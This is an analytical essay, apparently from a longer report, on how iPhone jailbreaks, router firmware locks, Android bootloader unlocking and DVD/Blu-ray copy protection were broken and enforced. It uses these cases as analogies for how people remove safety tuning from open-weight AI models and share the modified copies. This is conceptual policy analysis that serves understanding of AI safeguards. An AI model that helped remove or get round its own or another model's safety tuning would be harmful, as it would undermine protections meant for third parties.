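Jay Freeman created Cydia, for years the main source of software for jailbroken iPhones. *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* (Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant, 2017) reports his view that jailbreaks used to work for months but that by then Apple was blocking them immediately. Apple's earlier repair times only partly support him. Apple took about ten days to fix the flaw behind one popular jailbreak in July 2011, six weeks for another in 2013 and one week for a third in October 2015. Hackers kept up during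 those years because they soon found another flaw. Fast repairs hindered them much more once each new jailbreak required several flaws.

Owners also can't return to an old version of iOS once Apple stops signing it, because an iPhone installs only versions that Apple currently signs. SlashGear's *Can You Jailbreak iOS 26?* notes that anyone who moved to iOS 26 could not return to iOS 18. Owners can keep a jailbreak by refusing updates, but they may lose it if the phone develops a fault, because restoring the phone usually means installing a newer version. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, a 2025 opinion piece by a writer who had used jailbroken devices for 15 years, says that many people lost their jailbreaks this way and then lost interest.

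Apple lets owners refuse updates but makes refusing harder. MacRumors reported that from 8 October 2026, phones still on iOS 26 showed iOS 27 as the main update and listed the iOS 26 update in a smaller section below. Apple may also be able to block some jailbreaks without the owner's cooperation. Martin (2026) reports in *Jailbreak iOS 27* a developer's claim that Apple used its own servers to close a promising route into iOS 27.

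Even a flaw that Apple could not repair mattered less as the phones aged. The best-known one, in the read-only start-up program, became public in 2019 and affected hundreds of millions of devices, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). Newer iPhones did not have the flaw, and Apple did not offer iOS 17 on the affected ones. To use it, people had to keep an old phone, and on the iPhone 8 and X they also had to turn off the passcode.

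iDownloadBlog wrote in 2024 that the discovery of another flaw like this would be almost a miracle. One became public in June 2026. Belic (2026), in *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*, reports that it came from a company that sells hacking tools to government agencies. It affects iPhones first sold between 2018 and 2020. Two months later nobody had turned it into a complete jailbreak, according to iClarified, and even the newest affected model was six years old.

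### Fewer reasons, fewer users, fewer developers

Many features of today's iPhone existed first as add-ons for jailbroken phones. Jailbroken phones had home-screen widgets under iOS 8, six years before Apple introduced its own in iOS 14. Dark mode and third-party keyboards also appeared on jailbroken phones first. Freeman said in 2017 that a jailbreak had once offered features that were almost the reason to own the phone, but now offered only minor changes. In Europe, regulation has removed another motive. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak now that European Union rules have partly opened the iPhone. Fear of the law is a less likely cause of the decline, because the United States has exempted phone jailbreaking from its ban on breaking digital locks since 2010.

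Freeman described the result as a "death spiral." When fewer people jailbreak their phones, developers have less reason to write add-ons, and with fewer add-ons, even fewer people jailbreak. iDownloadBlog's figures fit this account. New add-ons appeared every day in the early years, but at most about once a week by the time of iOS 18. Apple sped up the loss of developers by hiring some of the best, including Linus Henze, whose published work had been the basis for Fröder's jailbreak.

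Jailbreaking has declined more slowly than Freeman expected, though. Hackers have released jailbreaks for nine more versions of iOS since he called the hobby basically over. iDownloadBlog's writer declared jailbreaking "officially a thing of the past" in 2025, about a year before the jailbreak for iOS 26. A community can lose most of its members and still produce a jailbreak if a few skilled people stay.

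The causes of the decline are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. Better protection lengthened the waits for jailbreaks, and long waits drove users away, though Apple's own features would have won over some of them anyway. The clearest evidence is the comparison between the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 17, which suggests that better protection was the main reason new phones stayed locked.

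### Breaks that nobody publishes

People who keep their methods private may still be able to break into an iPhone that has no public jailbreak. Cellebrite's *iOS risk for mobile app developers and security teams* warns app makers that they cannot reliably jailbreak new iPhones for testing. Cellebrite sells police forces tools for examining phones, and the warning does not show which iPhones the company itself can open.

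People who find a flaw in a current iPhone can earn more by reporting it to Apple for a reward or selling it to a company that supplies governments than by giving it away. A secret method is worth more to such a company than a published one. iDownloadBlog attributes much of the shortage of usable flaws to Apple's rewards. There is less direct evidence that private buyers also contribute to the shortage, but some customers clearly do obtain working methods. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that suspected Russia-aligned hackers had used a kit called DarkSword to break into Ukrainians' iPhones since at least late 2025.

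In March 2026 somebody posted the iPhone hacking tool DarkSword online, which left millions of users vulnerable, according to News Radio 1190 KEX's *Millions of iPhone Users Vulnerable After Hacking Tool Posted Online* (2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* that by August, seven or eight independent groups were using DarkSword code that had ended up on GitHub.

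The leak probably did little for people who wanted to unlock their own phones. Fröder's jailbreak has a component whose name resembles DarkSword's, so the leaked code may have supplied it. But iClarified credits the jailbreak's wider reach to two other components, and the iPhone 16 and 17 still had no public jailbreak. The leak helped criminals much more. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) traced more than 480 web domains that used advertisements to spread DarkSword and related kits between May and November. On a vulnerable iPhone, loading the page was enough to let attackers steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

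These attacks make it more dangerous to stay on old software, which most people with a jailbreak have to do. They also led Apple to patch very old systems. In March 2026 it updated iOS 15, then more than four years old, to stop a similar kit called Coruna, and for a time the update also blocked the public jailbreak on those phones.

In October 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris, and the jailbreak survived a restart, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that a skilled team can still break a new iPhone quickly. iOS 27 was about five weeks old, so Calif had taken roughly as long as the hackers who broke iOS 8 and iOS 9. AI may have helped, since Calif had described in April how it used Anthropic's model Claude to take apart an existing iPhone exploit.

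Days later Calif jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, as GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) reported. That speed is little evidence of how strong the lock was, since Calif already had a method for iOS 27. Calif did not plan to release a tool for owners, according to AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026). First-workaround time counts only public methods, so the iPhone Duo is still unbroken by that measure.

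Apple responded on 26 October with iOS 27.2, which fixed more than 150 flaws and made Calif's work considerably harder, according to Godard's *iOS 27.2 colmate plus de 150 failles de sécurité* (2026). But the repair may have been incomplete, because an update can stop new jailbreaks without removing one that is already installed. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported in November that hackers had shown a jailbreak that stayed in place after the phone was updated to iOS 27.2.

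### How Apple won the later rounds

The iPhone is evidence against the strong claim that the lock on any popular device soon breaks. Few products have been more popular, and hackers broke its first lock in 11 days, but ten years later public jailbreaks were becoming rare. The Xbox One's lock was strong from the start, whereas Apple's began weak and improved, so a forecast based on the iPhone's first few years would have been badly wrong.

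Apple could recover from jailbreaks because it kept control of the phones it had sold. It learned from each jailbreak what to repair, and most owners installed the repair because they wanted the other changes in the update. The developer of an open-weight model can also learn from each removal of its safety tuning, but can apply what it learns only to its next model. Paying people to report ways of removing the tuning would have the same limit.

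It also helped Apple that few people could still break its phones, and that most of them had reasons not to publish their methods. By contrast, removing a model's safety tuning has taken so little skill and money that a developer probably couldn't hire or pay off everyone able to do it.

Apple's success was also limited mainly to stopping ordinary owners. Spies, criminals and specialist companies still got into iPhones, especially those with old software. Stopping ordinary owners may be enough for Apple, because they could use a jailbreak to avoid its App Store. AI developers have more reason to worry about a small number of determined people, whom Apple has found hardest to keep out.

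## Routers and Android phones: firmware that vendors allow

Apple and most console makers tried to keep unapproved software off their devices. Several makers of routers and Android phones have allowed it, in one case by accident. Their record bears on whether people still try to break a lock when the maker lets them change the device, a question that the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One left open. Routers also have a different kind of lock, which a regulator required to protect other people.

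### How a licence opened the WRT54G

In December 2002, the American company Linksys began selling the WRT54G, a home wireless router. Its firmware contained Linux and other programs under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change such programs for free, but a company that sells a product containing them must offer the source code, the readable version that programmers work on. Linksys had not done so, and in June 2003 Miklas (2003) complained to the Linux developers' mailing list in *Linksys WRT54G and the GPL*. A Linksys employee had confirmed that the router used Linux and had promised to take the matter to management, but then stopped replying.

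Linksys probably did not know what was in the firmware it was selling. Smith (2021) explains in *The Default Router* that Linksys bought its chips from Broadcom, which had left the firmware to a developer overseas. Cisco, the networking company that bought Linksys for $500 million in 2003, had also missed the problem. The complaint about the firmware spread on the technology site Slashdot, and Linksys published the code about a month later. Developers soon found fault with the published code, as Miklas (2003) reported that September in *Linksys WRT54G*.

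Programmers used the Linksys code to start OpenWrt in January 2004, according to OpenWrt's history. They also tried to rewrite most of the proprietary parts that router makers had included with the open code. DD-WRT, another replacement for the WRT54G's firmware, followed a year later.

None of these people had to break a lock. OpenWrt began thirteen months after the router went on sale because it took that long to enforce a licence and write software. Listing those thirteen months in a table like Steil's would make the WRT54G look better protected than the Xbox 360.

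Linksys later replaced Linux with proprietary software in new versions of the WRT54G and gave them less memory and storage, which made custom firmware difficult to install. Customers were angry, and the company brought out the WRT54GL, which ran Linux and had the original specification. Smith reports that this model was still earning Linksys millions of dollars a year in 2016.

Linksys could change its future routers, but it could not withdraw code that people had already downloaded and were free to share. A company that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position. Linksys did find, however, that some customers would pay for openness, which it had not meant to offer.

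### A rule to protect airport radar

Some changes that owners made could affect other people. HyperWRT, an early modification of the WRT54G's firmware, let owners boost the radio's power. A stronger signal reaches further, but it can interfere with other people's equipment and exceed the limits set by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Miklas had already noted in 2003 that some companies hesitated to release open-source software for their radios because they feared this kind of change.

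The FCC was more worried about the 5 GHz band, which Wi-Fi shares with the weather radar at major airports. The radar detects wind shear and other hazards to aircraft, according to an FCC notice about its enforcement work. Wi-Fi devices may use the radar's part of the band only if they monitor for radar signals and change channels when they detect one. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration reported in early 2009 that Wi-Fi equipment was interfering with its radar.

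The FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014) therefore required manufacturers to prevent unauthorised software changes in all 5 GHz devices of this type. Manufacturers could choose the method but had to describe it when they applied for approval to sell a device. According to the official summary in the Federal Register (2014), the aim was to protect every authorised service in the band, not only weather radar.

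The FCC turned down several stricter proposals. A broadcasters' association wanted any device with altered software to stop working. Cisco suggested that such a device lose only the frequencies where radar operates. The FCC considered it unnecessary to disable modified devices and doubted that the benefit would justify the cost. It also decided against making every device transmit an identifier. Its field experience suggested that identifiers would help to trace interference, but it preferred to prevent interference.

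Cisco's idea deserved more attention than it got. It would have let owners install any firmware they liked, while removing only the ability that could endanger aircraft.

### How much interference modified routers caused

The FCC's order relies on individual cases as evidence, citing sixteen enforcement documents from 2010 to 2013 that name eleven companies, including AT&T. Most of the interference came from equipment that was approved for other frequencies, illegally modified, and run at high power in an elevated place. The FCC traced no case to approved equipment that was working properly.

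These cases show that modified equipment can do harm, but they are poor evidence against OpenWrt or DD-WRT, because most of the trouble seems to have come from internet providers with outdoor transmitters rather than home users. Where the FCC found a specific cause, it was usually a change to the software's settings, which doesn't require custom firmware. Some models let users switch off the radar detection. Engineers at another US agency, the NTIA (2010), also studied why some devices failed to detect the radar, a fault that could presumably occur in an unmodified device.

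The cases also do not show what share of modified routers ever interfered with anything. They do not include the total number of modified devices in use, and investigators were more likely to find a powerful transmitter on a tower than a home router that interfered briefly.

The interference continued after the rule took effect. In August 2019, the FCC issued a warning about several companies that had disturbed the weather radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico (Fraser, 2019). The source was again outdoor equipment, mainly belonging to internet providers. Some of it may have been older than the rule, so the warning does not prove that the new locks failed.

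### How TP-Link came to lock everything

The 2014 order did not require routers to reject all custom firmware. But in *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015), a guide for companies applying for approval, the FCC asked how they protected a device against third-party firmware "such as DD-WRT". A manufacturer could easily read this as an instruction to block such firmware.

The FCC was also proposing to extend the security requirement to more kinds of device. Thousands of people commented, more than a thousand of them through a website run by the digital-rights group EFF. Julius Knapp, the head of the FCC's engineering office, replied in a November 2015 blog post, which Ronan (2015) copied in *FCC update re*. He wrote that the FCC had never intended to block all open-source firmware and had revised the guide to cover only changes that break the radio limits.

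By then the router maker TP-Link had already begun to lock out third-party firmware, according to EFF. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) reports that Linksys had instead worked with open-source developers to look for a way to comply, and that Asus also said it would keep supporting people who modified their routers. So the rule did not force TP-Link to block all third-party firmware; doing so was probably just the cheapest way to be sure of complying.

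In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation. Some of its routers had let users exceed American power limits by choosing another country in the settings. That option was part of TP-Link's own software, so the company's lock against other people's firmware did not prevent the violation. CommLawBlog (2016) places the violation in the 5 GHz band, but that seems to be a mistake. According to Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, an FCC spokesperson told Ars Technica that it concerned the 2.4 GHz band.

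In an unusual part of the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install third-party firmware. EFF called this a requirement to allow such firmware, but the article that Lunarsoft reposted describes a weaker duty to investigate ways of allowing it securely. The FCC's enforcement chief said that users were "otherwise free to customize their routers", as SpeedGuide reported, but CommLawBlog pointed out that no FCC rule required routers to accept third-party software. A week after the settlement, TP-Link said that outside developers would have to show that their firmware gave no access to the radio's frequency or power controls, but these developers were volunteers and the company had little reason to be persuaded.

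American owners can apparently still install their own firmware on their routers. In March 2026 the FCC banned the sale of new router models made abroad, citing national security. Gingerich (2026), in *What the FCC router ban means for FOSS*, argues that the ban does not restrict what people install on routers they already own. Gingerich's employer, the Software Freedom Conservancy, has an interest in the answer because it helped to create a router that runs OpenWrt. The ban does affect makers' own updates for existing foreign-made routers, which the FCC first guaranteed only until March 2027 and then, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money*, until at least January 2029. OpenWrt supports many routers for ten or fifteen years after their release. On an old router, custom firmware may be the only source of security fixes, so a lock that blocks it can leave the router less safe.

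### A lock that protects other people

Of all the device locks, the router's is the closest in purpose to safety tuning. The radio rules behind it protect airline passengers, neighbours and other users of the spectrum, and a model's refusals are meant mostly to protect people other than the one typing the request. A console maker, by contrast, locks its products mainly to protect its income from games.

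A company has more reason to design a lock carefully when the lock protects its own revenue. Microsoft lost money when people copied Xbox games, so it had a reason to pay for a good lock and to think about whom it was keeping out. A router maker loses nothing when a customer boosts a signal, so it has reason to do only what the regulator demands, even if the result also blocks harmless software. An AI developer under similar pressure might train its model to refuse anything that looks dangerous, including harmless requests.

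EFF described two ways for a router maker to allow harmless changes and block harmful ones. The maker can lock only the low-level firmware that controls the radio, or it can build a radio that physically cannot exceed the limits. EFF disliked the partial lock because the owner would never fully control the device. But the partial lock is a workable compromise, since the dangerous settings are few and are in a separate component.

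Safety tuning has no separate component to lock, so a developer cannot make a model's refusals about weapons permanent while letting users change its refusals about fiction. Someone who retrains the model to write violent stories may also weaken its refusals on other subjects, intentionally or not.

Firmware cannot make a radio transmit on a frequency that its hardware cannot reach. A closer counterpart to this limit is data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of a model's training so that the model never learns it. The comparison is imperfect because a user can train the model further on the missing material, whereas a router's owner would need to replace the radio.

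Regulators could accept imperfect locks on routers partly because they could find the worst offenders afterwards. Radio interference comes from a particular place, so FCC teams could go out with aviation staff, find the transmitter and fine the company that ran it. AI developers cannot count on this, because running a modified model at home produces no such signal.

### Unlocking an Android phone with permission

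Most Android phones come with a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Google designed Android so that owners can unlock the bootloader in the phone's developer options, as the Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* describes. On phones that offer this option, owners can replace the maker's version of Android with another, such as the volunteer-maintained LineageOS, without anyone having to find a security flaw first.

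However, unlocking has drawbacks. A buyer's guide by Faceofit (2025) lists the effect on the warranty, a fuse in Samsung phones that cannot be reset, and Google's Play Integrity checks. A mistake during installation can also leave the phone unusable, and some features may stop working. *The grim future for LineageOS and custom Android ROMs*, a user's forum post, reports that calls over 4G and Wi-Fi failed on Samsung phones with LineageOS because Samsung used its own software for those calls.

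Play Integrity relies on remote attestation, a way for a server to check what software a device is running. Protected hardware in the phone signs a report that includes whether the bootloader is locked. The owner cannot easily forge the signature, so a bank can tell that a phone is unlocked and block its app there. Contactless payments may stop working for the same reason.

Attestation makes a changed phone less useful but does not prevent anyone from changing it. Sony similarly keeps unlocked consoles off its online network. This gives the maker and the app companies some power over phones people already own, but only because the owners want something from a server. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable service to withhold.

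Some phone makers have stopped allowing bootloader unlocking. Samsung's restriction on North American models dates to 2016, according to the forum post. Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (July 2025) reported that the company appeared to be removing the option elsewhere too, with version 8 of its One UI software. According to 9to5Google, Samsung itself would still be able to unlock phones, and the change might also reach phones already on sale. Xiaomi had ended unlocking in China earlier, and Asus has also stopped allowing it, according to the forum post. Nothing, a smaller phone company, still allowed it in 2025, according to Faceofit.

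The usual argument for removing the option is security, and BGR's *Some Android Phones Are Becoming More Like iPhones In One Crucial Way* accepts that a permanently locked phone is safer. But an update that removes the option also shows that a maker can withdraw permission it has given. Samsung could withdraw a setting, whereas Linksys could not take back code it had published under the GPL.

### Does permission reduce the demand for breaks?

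9to5Google reports that Xiaomi users in China took fairly drastic steps after they lost the official option to unlock their bootloaders, which is what one would expect from Steil's account of the PlayStation 3. This is only an anecdote, and it concerns few people, since most buyers never do anything that requires an unlocked bootloader.

Samsung's phones would provide a better test of whether permission reduces demand for hacking. For about nine years, owners in North America could not unlock models that were unlockable elsewhere. If permission reduces demand, hackers should have put more effort into the North American versions. The comparison would still be complicated, because Americans who wanted custom software could buy a phone from another maker. Similarly, people who wanted to run OpenWrt on a router could buy the WRT54GL, so they had little reason to struggle with the restricted WRT54G.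 A product that permits modification can therefore reduce efforts to unlock a restricted one, even if it comes from a different maker. An open-weight model that refuses few harmless requests might likewise reduce interest in modifying stricter models.

When vendors let users unlock the bootloader, the contest can also shift to other restrictions. Faceofit describes an arms race over Play Integrity, in which people with unlocked phones try to pass its checks so that they can use the apps they lost access to by unlocking.

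Permission also doesn't stop people who want to do what the rules forbid. The internet providers that interfered with airport radar wanted frequencies and power levels that the rules denied them, and the freedom to install OpenWrt would not have changed that. Microsoft's developer mode on the Xbox One similarly offered pirates nothing. An AI developer whose models stopped refusing harmless requests would still face the people it most wants to stop.

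## DVDs: what changes when the protected thing is a file

Someone who unlocks a console or a phone unlocks one device, and other owners still have to unlock their own. But once one person has removed the protection from a film on a DVD, the result is an ordinary computer file that everyone else can copy without dealing with the protection. A modified AI model is also a file, so DVDs may be a better precedent for it than consoles, phones or routers.

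### How the DVD lock broke

Film studios were slow to release films in digital form because a digital copy can be almost as good as the original. They began selling DVDs in 1997, after agreeing with electronics and computer companies on an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, CSS turns the film into gibberish, and a player needs the decryption method and a set of secret numbers called player keys to reverse this. Manufacturers got the keys for an administrative fee, but had to keep them secret and build players that could show a film but not copy it.

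Every DVD player had to contain a secret key that could decrypt the films, so anyone who bought a player also got the key. Apple's arrangement doesn't have this weakness, because the public key inside an iPhone is not a secret.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player for Windows and extracted its keys. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that removed a DVD's encryption and saved the film to a hard disk. DeCSS appeared online on 6 October and its source code about three weeks later, according to Premo (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, a California appeal ruling.

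CSS had lasted between two and three years, longer than the lock on any console in Steil's table except the PlayStation 3. But it probably lasted that long because a decrypted film was a file of several gigabytes, which few people had a use for. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, points out that the break came very soon after better compression, storage and internet connections had made it practical to share films. The date of the first workaround is also uncertain. In July 1999 somebody wrote on Slashdot that all the parts needed to decode DVDs in software were already available.

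Steil's account of console hacking fits DVDs fairly well. Nobody had released a licensed DVD player for Linux, and Linux users had set up a forum to look for a way around CSS. The evidence before the Second Circuit suggested that Johansen was also trying to make a Linux player. But DeCSS ran on Windows, so far more people could use it than had wanted a Linux player.

### The darknet

Biddle and colleagues use "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies people use to share digital content, including discs that friends copy for each other. (The word now usually refers to hidden parts of the internet.) They make three assumptions:

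- Some users will have any widely distributed film, song or program in a form they can copy.
- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, copy protection can delay the first leak but cannot prevent it, and one leak is enough to supply everyone.

The paper also defines "break once, break everywhere". A protection scheme is weak if what someone learns by breaking one player can be used to break all the others of its kind, and strong if that knowledge is useless elsewhere. CSS is the paper's main example of a weak scheme. The energy meters that each have their own key come closer to a strong one.

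A strong scheme can still fail to protect a film. Even if breaking one DVD player taught people nothing about breaking others, the owner of that player could decrypt a film and share the file with people who had never broken a player. Protecting content therefore requires stopping the spread of unprotected copies as well as the spread of the method.

Biddle and colleagues argue that protection can be effective, depending on how copies spread. Even a weak scheme would work very well if the darknet consisted of small groups with no links between them, because each group would have to break it separately. But if copies reached everyone instantly, even a sophisticated scheme would fail. Most real cases lie between these extremes, so they call for measurements of how fast copies spread. In 2002, people could easily download songs, but downloading a film was hard enough that only someone very determined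 or very short of money would do it to avoid a rental fee of a few dollars.

Copies also spread unevenly. On Gnutella, a popular file-sharing network, a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files, which gave lawyers a manageable number of targets. Napster, an earlier service, kept a central index of files, and its users left when a court made it remove copyrighted songs from that index.

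A critic quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *peer to peer and exponential math* (2006) complained that the darknet argument "simply proves too much". Some people get round every law, but that doesn't justify abolishing laws, and a law can be worthwhile if it makes a black market smaller. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the darknet paper as proof that protection is pointless. It is a weaker objection to the paper itself, which acknowledges that protection works where copies spread slowly.

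Seltzer, in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance*, identifies a more important limit, which is that the argument assumes many people want the material. Some people will be willing to decrypt a hit film and pass it on, but there may never be enough people willing to do the same for something unpopular. This is close to the weak form of the claim about device locks, in which popularity and motive determine how soon a workaround appears.

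### Counting the hours

A simple formula shows how much difference a file makes. Suppose the first break takes F hours of work and each user then needs c hours to benefit from it, so N users need F + Nc hours in total. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose F is 1,000 hours and N is 10,000 users. If each console owner has to spend two hours on the procedure, the total is 1,000 + 10,000 × 2 = 21,000 hours. If users only have to download a file, c is close to zero and the total is about 1,000 hours.

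| Illustrative case | Console (c = 2) | File (c near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One break | 21,000 hours | about 1,000 hours |
| First break twice as hard | 22,000 hours | about 2,000 hours |
| One patch, then a second break as hard as the first | 42,000 hours | about 1,000 hours |

The last row holds only if every console owner installs the patch and then has to start again, but a patch doesn't change a file that people have already downloaded.

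The totals understate the difference because they don't show who does the work. Ordinary owners do 20,000 of the 21,000 hours for the console, so the maker can deter many of them by making the procedure tedious or risky. With the file, one person or group does nearly all the work. Doubling the difficulty of the break doubles the total, but this protects the file only if nobody in the world is willing to spend 2,000 hours on it.

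For DVDs, c was not close to zero at first. In 2000, an expert working for the studios took 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt a film with DeCSS. After compressing it, the expert needed another 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the picture. Those hours belong to F because nobody who copied the finished file had to repeat the work. But trading one film for another over the internet took about six hours, although the computers needed little attention. As home connections became faster, c fell without anyone finding a better way to break CSS.

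The same can happen to an AI model. A modified copy that few people can run today will reach more users when suitable computers become cheaper, even if nobody works on the model again.

### Blu-ray and the attempt to repair a broken lock

Biddle and colleagues also describe renewability, the maker's ability to update a protection scheme after a break. CSS could not easily recover once its keys were public. Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD-DVD used AACS, a newer scheme designed to recover from a break.

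AACS also relied on secret keys inside players. If a key leaked, the studios could make new discs that did not work with it. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls this blacklisting and describes its first real test.

By December 2006, people were already decrypting individual discs, but somebody had to obtain each film and publish its key. In February 2007, somebody published a single key that could apparently decrypt every HD-DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, without separate work on each film. Princeton CITP attributed this to a quirk in how the keys on existing discs had been chosen.

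The organisation that ran AACS could not blacklist the leaked keys immediately, because honest customers' software players would have stopped playing new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) reports that the organisation had the software companies issue free updates with new keys. The companies also had to restructure their programs so that attackers could not find the new keys by repeating the same steps. This took months, and the studios reportedly postponed some films while they waited. The AACS licence caused a further delay, because it gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice before anyone could blacklist their keys.

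The first discs that the leaked keys could not unlock were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the keys failed. But on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to copy the new discs. It had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the studios blacklisted all the others.

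In April, Princeton CITP had guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the updated software. If every new break took three weeks and every blacklisting took 90 days, discs on sale would be secure for 21 of every 111 days, or about 19% of the time. SlySoft eliminated the secure period by keeping a key in reserve, which made the new discs copyable five days before their release.

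One round is limited evidence, and the AACS organisation might have negotiated a shorter notice period. But Princeton CITP estimated that making and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks, while attackers could collect spare keys in advance. Each new key also opened every disc already on sale, including those that had briefly been secure.

Apple's repairs worked much better because an update changes phones people already own. Blacklisting could change only discs the studios had not yet manufactured, and the studios could do nothing about copies already on people's computers. A vendor can therefore repair only what it is still able to change, however quickly it responds.

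### Permission to unlock, but no tools

The law also supported the studios. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. It separately bans tools for bypassing measures that prevent copying or otherwise protect the copyright owner's rights.

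The law contains exceptions for some encryption research and for making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also considers whether the ban on getting round access controls is preventing people from using protected works lawfully, and can exempt those people from the ban. The Librarian's exemptions do not apply to the bans on tools. Seltzer explains that the 2010 exemption for phone jailbreaking excused an owner who jailbroke a phone but did not allow anyone else to offer the tools or the service.

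In terms of the formula, this gives owners a right to the result but leaves them to put in F themselves. If the tool ban worked perfectly, 10,000 owners working 1,000 hours each would spend ten million hours in total. In practice, iPhone owners used jailbreaks that hackers released for everyone, and few could have exercised the right any other way.

The main test of the tool ban concerned DeCSS. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program on its website in November 1999, along with links to other sites that offered it. Eight film studios sued. The trial court rejected the defense's argument that CSS was too weak to count as an effective protection. It accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. In August 2000 it ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it, and the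 Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001.

A case in California ended differently. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted DeCSS for revealing a trade secret. Bunner told PBS (2003) that the aim was to make an open-source DVD player possible. The association won a preliminary order in January 2000, but the appeal court overturned it in 2004. Premo wrote that DeCSS had spread so quickly that anyone interested could get it, which left no secret for the order to protect.

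The trial judge in California had feared that such a result would encourage people to post stolen secrets as widely and quickly as possible. Premo answered that refusing a preliminary order does not protect a wrongdoer from losing at trial. The two cases show that the effect of wide copying depends on the legal basis of the claim. Wide copying defeated the claim that CSS was secret, but the New York order applied to Corley even though hundreds of other sites had posted the program. A Norwegian court had already acquitted Johansen in January 2003, according to PBS.

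### What enforcement did to availability

Enforcement removed some copies of DeCSS but did not make it hard to find. Between 4 and 23 November 1999, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the DVD Copy Control Association had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries. About 93 of those pages, or 79%, were still up.

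The lawsuit then gave people a new reason to spread the program. Some handed out disks at the California courthouse, others printed parts of the code on T-shirts, and others held contests for the best ways to distribute it. Nearly two years later, the Second Circuit ruled against Corley and acknowledged that DeCSS was still widely available.

In *Measuring the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Against the Darknet*, the lawyer Fred von Lohmann (2004) judged the law by its effect on copying. According to EFF, where he worked, he mainly argued that the law had completely failed to prevent widespread illegal copying, because a single unprotected copy can be enough to defeat the protection. In Princeton CITP's *DMCA, and Disrupting the Darknet*, the computer scientist Ed Felten agreed that the law had failed to keep films and music off the darknet, but he also reported a counter-argument that it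 might still make the darknet more expensive and difficult to use.

That counter-argument is reasonable, since Napster lost its users when it lost most of its index. Enforcement works better against a large service than against a small program that anyone can repost. Seltzer thinks the ban on tools mainly restrains companies, which are easy to find and have money to lose, and does little to stop people who copy illegally. Someone who wanted to copy a DVD could find a free program. SlySoft could sell its product from Antigua, but a well-known American electronics company could not safely sell a similar one.

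There is less evidence about console tools. The legal trouble over the PlayStation 3 may have helped persuade fail0verflow to keep its Wii U method private, but other people released hacks anyway. Stopping a company from selling a tool may also achieve little if hobbyists can copy the tool, as they did with OzMods' USB device.

Seltzer writes that widely used locks, from those on DVDs to the PlayStation 3's, were broken relatively quickly despite the law. The PlayStation 3 is a poor example, because its lock lasted almost four years. But the law probably had little to do with that, since it also covered the consoles that hackers broke within months.

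### Model weights have no key to hide

An open-weight model satisfies the darknet paper's first assumption as soon as its developer releases it, because anyone can then get a copy without breaking any protection. The copy includes the safety tuning, and the first person to remove the tuning and share the result plays the same role as the first person to share a decrypted film.

Safety tuning, however, does not rely on a secret key, without which an encrypted film is useless. The user only needs to change the model's behaviour. No leaked key can therefore suddenly open every model, as the one published in February 2007 opened every Blu-ray disc, but the developer also has no key to blacklist.

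Biddle and colleagues thought it easier to protect a program from tampering than to protect a film, because a film's protection also has to hide secrets. A developer can protect a program by adding a check that stops it from running on an unlicensed computer and making that check hard to remove. Model weights contain no such check, so AI developers cannot protect them this way, even though they have no secrets to hide. Biddle and colleagues also noted that every copy-protection system companies had deployed for ordinary programs had been broken.

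"Break once, break everywhere" can apply to a model in two ways. A method of removing safety tuning may work on many models, as DeCSS worked on many films, and people can share a modified copy of a single model. Developers could try to prevent the first by training each model differently, so that each one took fresh work to modify. That would raise F for each model but not c, because people could still share the modified copy. A developer would gain time before the first modified copy appeared, but very little afterwards.

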